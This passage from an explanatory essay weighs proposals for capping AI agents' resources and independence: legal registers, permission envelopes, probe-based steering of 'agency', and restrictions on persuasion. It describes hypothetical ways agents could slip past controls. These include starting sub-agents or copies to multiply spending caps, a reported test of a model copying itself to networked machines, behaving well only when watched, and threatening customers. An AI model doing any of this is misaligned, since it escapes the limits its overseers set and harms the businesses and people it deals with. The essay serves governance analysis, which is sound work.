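*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that each agent have an identifier linking it to a legal entity with human oversight. Other agents would refuse to deal with an agent that lacked this link. The entities could not be "solely backed by AI agents themselves", which would rule out a company with no human members. A company owned by a person but run by an AI might also fail the test if the owner never supervised it.

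Blycha and colleagues compare several more detailed plans. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration:

- At the basic level, an agent gets a unique identifier.
- At the standard level, the register also records its function, the party responsible for it, its access to data and its degree of autonomy. In exchange, that party gets some legal protection.
- At the full level, the party also posts a bond and accepts a procedure for resolving disputes.

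Avishka Wickramaratna's plan is closer to a cap. Each registered agent would have a "permission envelope" with limits on its spending, borrowing, types of asset and power to delegate, as well as an expiry date.

The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. But registration doesn't control what a system does afterward, and the requirement probably doesn't cover most AI agents.

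Blycha and colleagues promote their own architecture, in which software checks each important act against the agent's recorded authority before the agent carries it out. An act outside that authority either fails or goes to a person for approval. Each sub-agent gets its own entry under the agent that started it, and authority narrows with each step down the chain.

| Proposal | What the register records | What it limits |
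|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The legal entity behind the agent | Who will deal with the agent |
| Werbach | An identifier, with more detail and a bond at higher levels | Nothing in advance, though the bond can pay for harm |
| Wickramaratna | The agent's permissions | Spending, borrowing, types of asset and delegation |
| European Union | The high-risk system and its provider | Sale or use before registration |
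| Blycha and colleagues | The responsible person and the agent's authority | Each act outside that authority |

All five would help an outsider trace this agent to Tern, if the register covered agents of its kind. The last column matters more for a cap, but none of its limits is a running total across the account, the customer and the repair company. A spending limit in the permission envelope would apply to the repair company only if the company's payments went through the same envelope. Narrowing a sub-agent's authority also doesn't limit total spending. An agent that can spend $10,000 might start twenty sub-agents that can each spend $9,000, or $180,000 in total.

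This problem is much worse because AIs are easy to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose property rights for AIs partly because an AI can be copied in seconds, while a child takes decades to grow up. If each copy had its own $100,000 cap, a hundred copies could control $10 million. A register would therefore have to record which agents belong together, not just give each one a number.

Agents outside the register are another problem. If a model broke into other machines and copied itself there, the copies would have no registration and no responsible owner. In a simplified test by Anthropic, cited by Blycha and colleagues, an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the test doesn't show how often the model would succeed against real defenses.

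Blycha and colleagues argue that such an agent would have fewer ways to get money or computing power as more businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents. They concede that their system would not stop the agent from taking over a machine. Their argument is stronger for Tern's agent, which needs suppliers and banks, than for an agent that steals its computing power. The argument also depends on early adoption, since unregistered agents can trade with each other and with any business that doesn't check.

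### Ceilings on agency

A regulator could also limit how independently an agent behaves, regardless of what it owns. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring an agent's "agency" by three properties. Preference rigidity is how consistent the agent's preferences are across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person, and goal persistence is how long it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

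They would measure these inside the model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers would record these numbers while the model worked through scenarios that called for more or less persistence, for example, and train a simple program called a probe to estimate the level from them. A second probe would find the direction in which to shift the numbers to raise or lower it. The adjustment is

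new numbers = old numbers + (strength × direction).

Software would adjust the strength until the first probe measured the level that the operator or regulator had chosen, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent working on a power grid might have to stay at a low level of independence, while a research assistant could have more. There could also be a limit on independence above which nobody could develop or deploy any agent.

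This may be harder to fool than a test that only looks at what an agent says, because an agent could behave well when it knows someone is watching. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested it. They build on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal guesses about its user's age, gender, education and income. Persistence over weeks of work may be much harder to locate than a guess about someone's age. Boddy and Joseph also say their three properties are a starting point and may not be enough.

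Tern would find it difficult to apply a ceiling by itself if it rents the model from a developer, because it can't see or adjust the numbers inside the model. It doesn't need that access to set a spending cap.

The two kinds of limit also restrict different things. If Tern lowered its agent's independence, the agent might ask a person before each purchase, and an official judging control in fact might then leave the repair company out of the agent's total. But the agent's legal authority over the money would stay the same. An extremely persistent agent with a $50 card could still do harm, for example by writing malicious software, even though little would count toward a spending cap. Several agents with low persistence might also form a persistent group if one of them started another whenever the last gave up.

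### Influence that has no percentage

Suppose Tern's agent also advises a hospital, which spends $500,000 a year on equipment. The hospital's purchasing manager makes every decision and nearly always follows the agent's advice. The agent has no authority over the money, no right to acquire it and no share in the gains, so none of the hospital's spending counts toward the $70,000 or the $360,000.

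Tern could estimate how persuasive the agent is by giving its advice to only some clients, chosen at random. If 40 percent of the advised clients bought a certain printer and 25 percent of the rest did, the advice changed the decision for about 15 percent of clients. But Tern couldn't tell from this average which clients had changed their minds, so it wouldn't know whose money to add to the agent's total. Counting every client who followed the advice would include people who would have bought the printer anyway.

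Other kinds of influence are just as hard to express as a percentage. An agent might learn a company's secrets, threaten to stop providing a service, or decide which three suppliers a manager sees. A business's dependence on an agent can't be given a percentage either, as with Virgin America's dependence on its brand.

Regulators deal with some of these by restricting conduct. Vanguard's agreement with the FDIC, for example, forbids it to pressure a bank by threatening to sell shares. Tern could likewise forbid its agent to threaten customers, and could search the agent's messages for threats. Forbidding persuasion would be much harder, because the hospital is paying for advice that it hopes will change some of its decisions.
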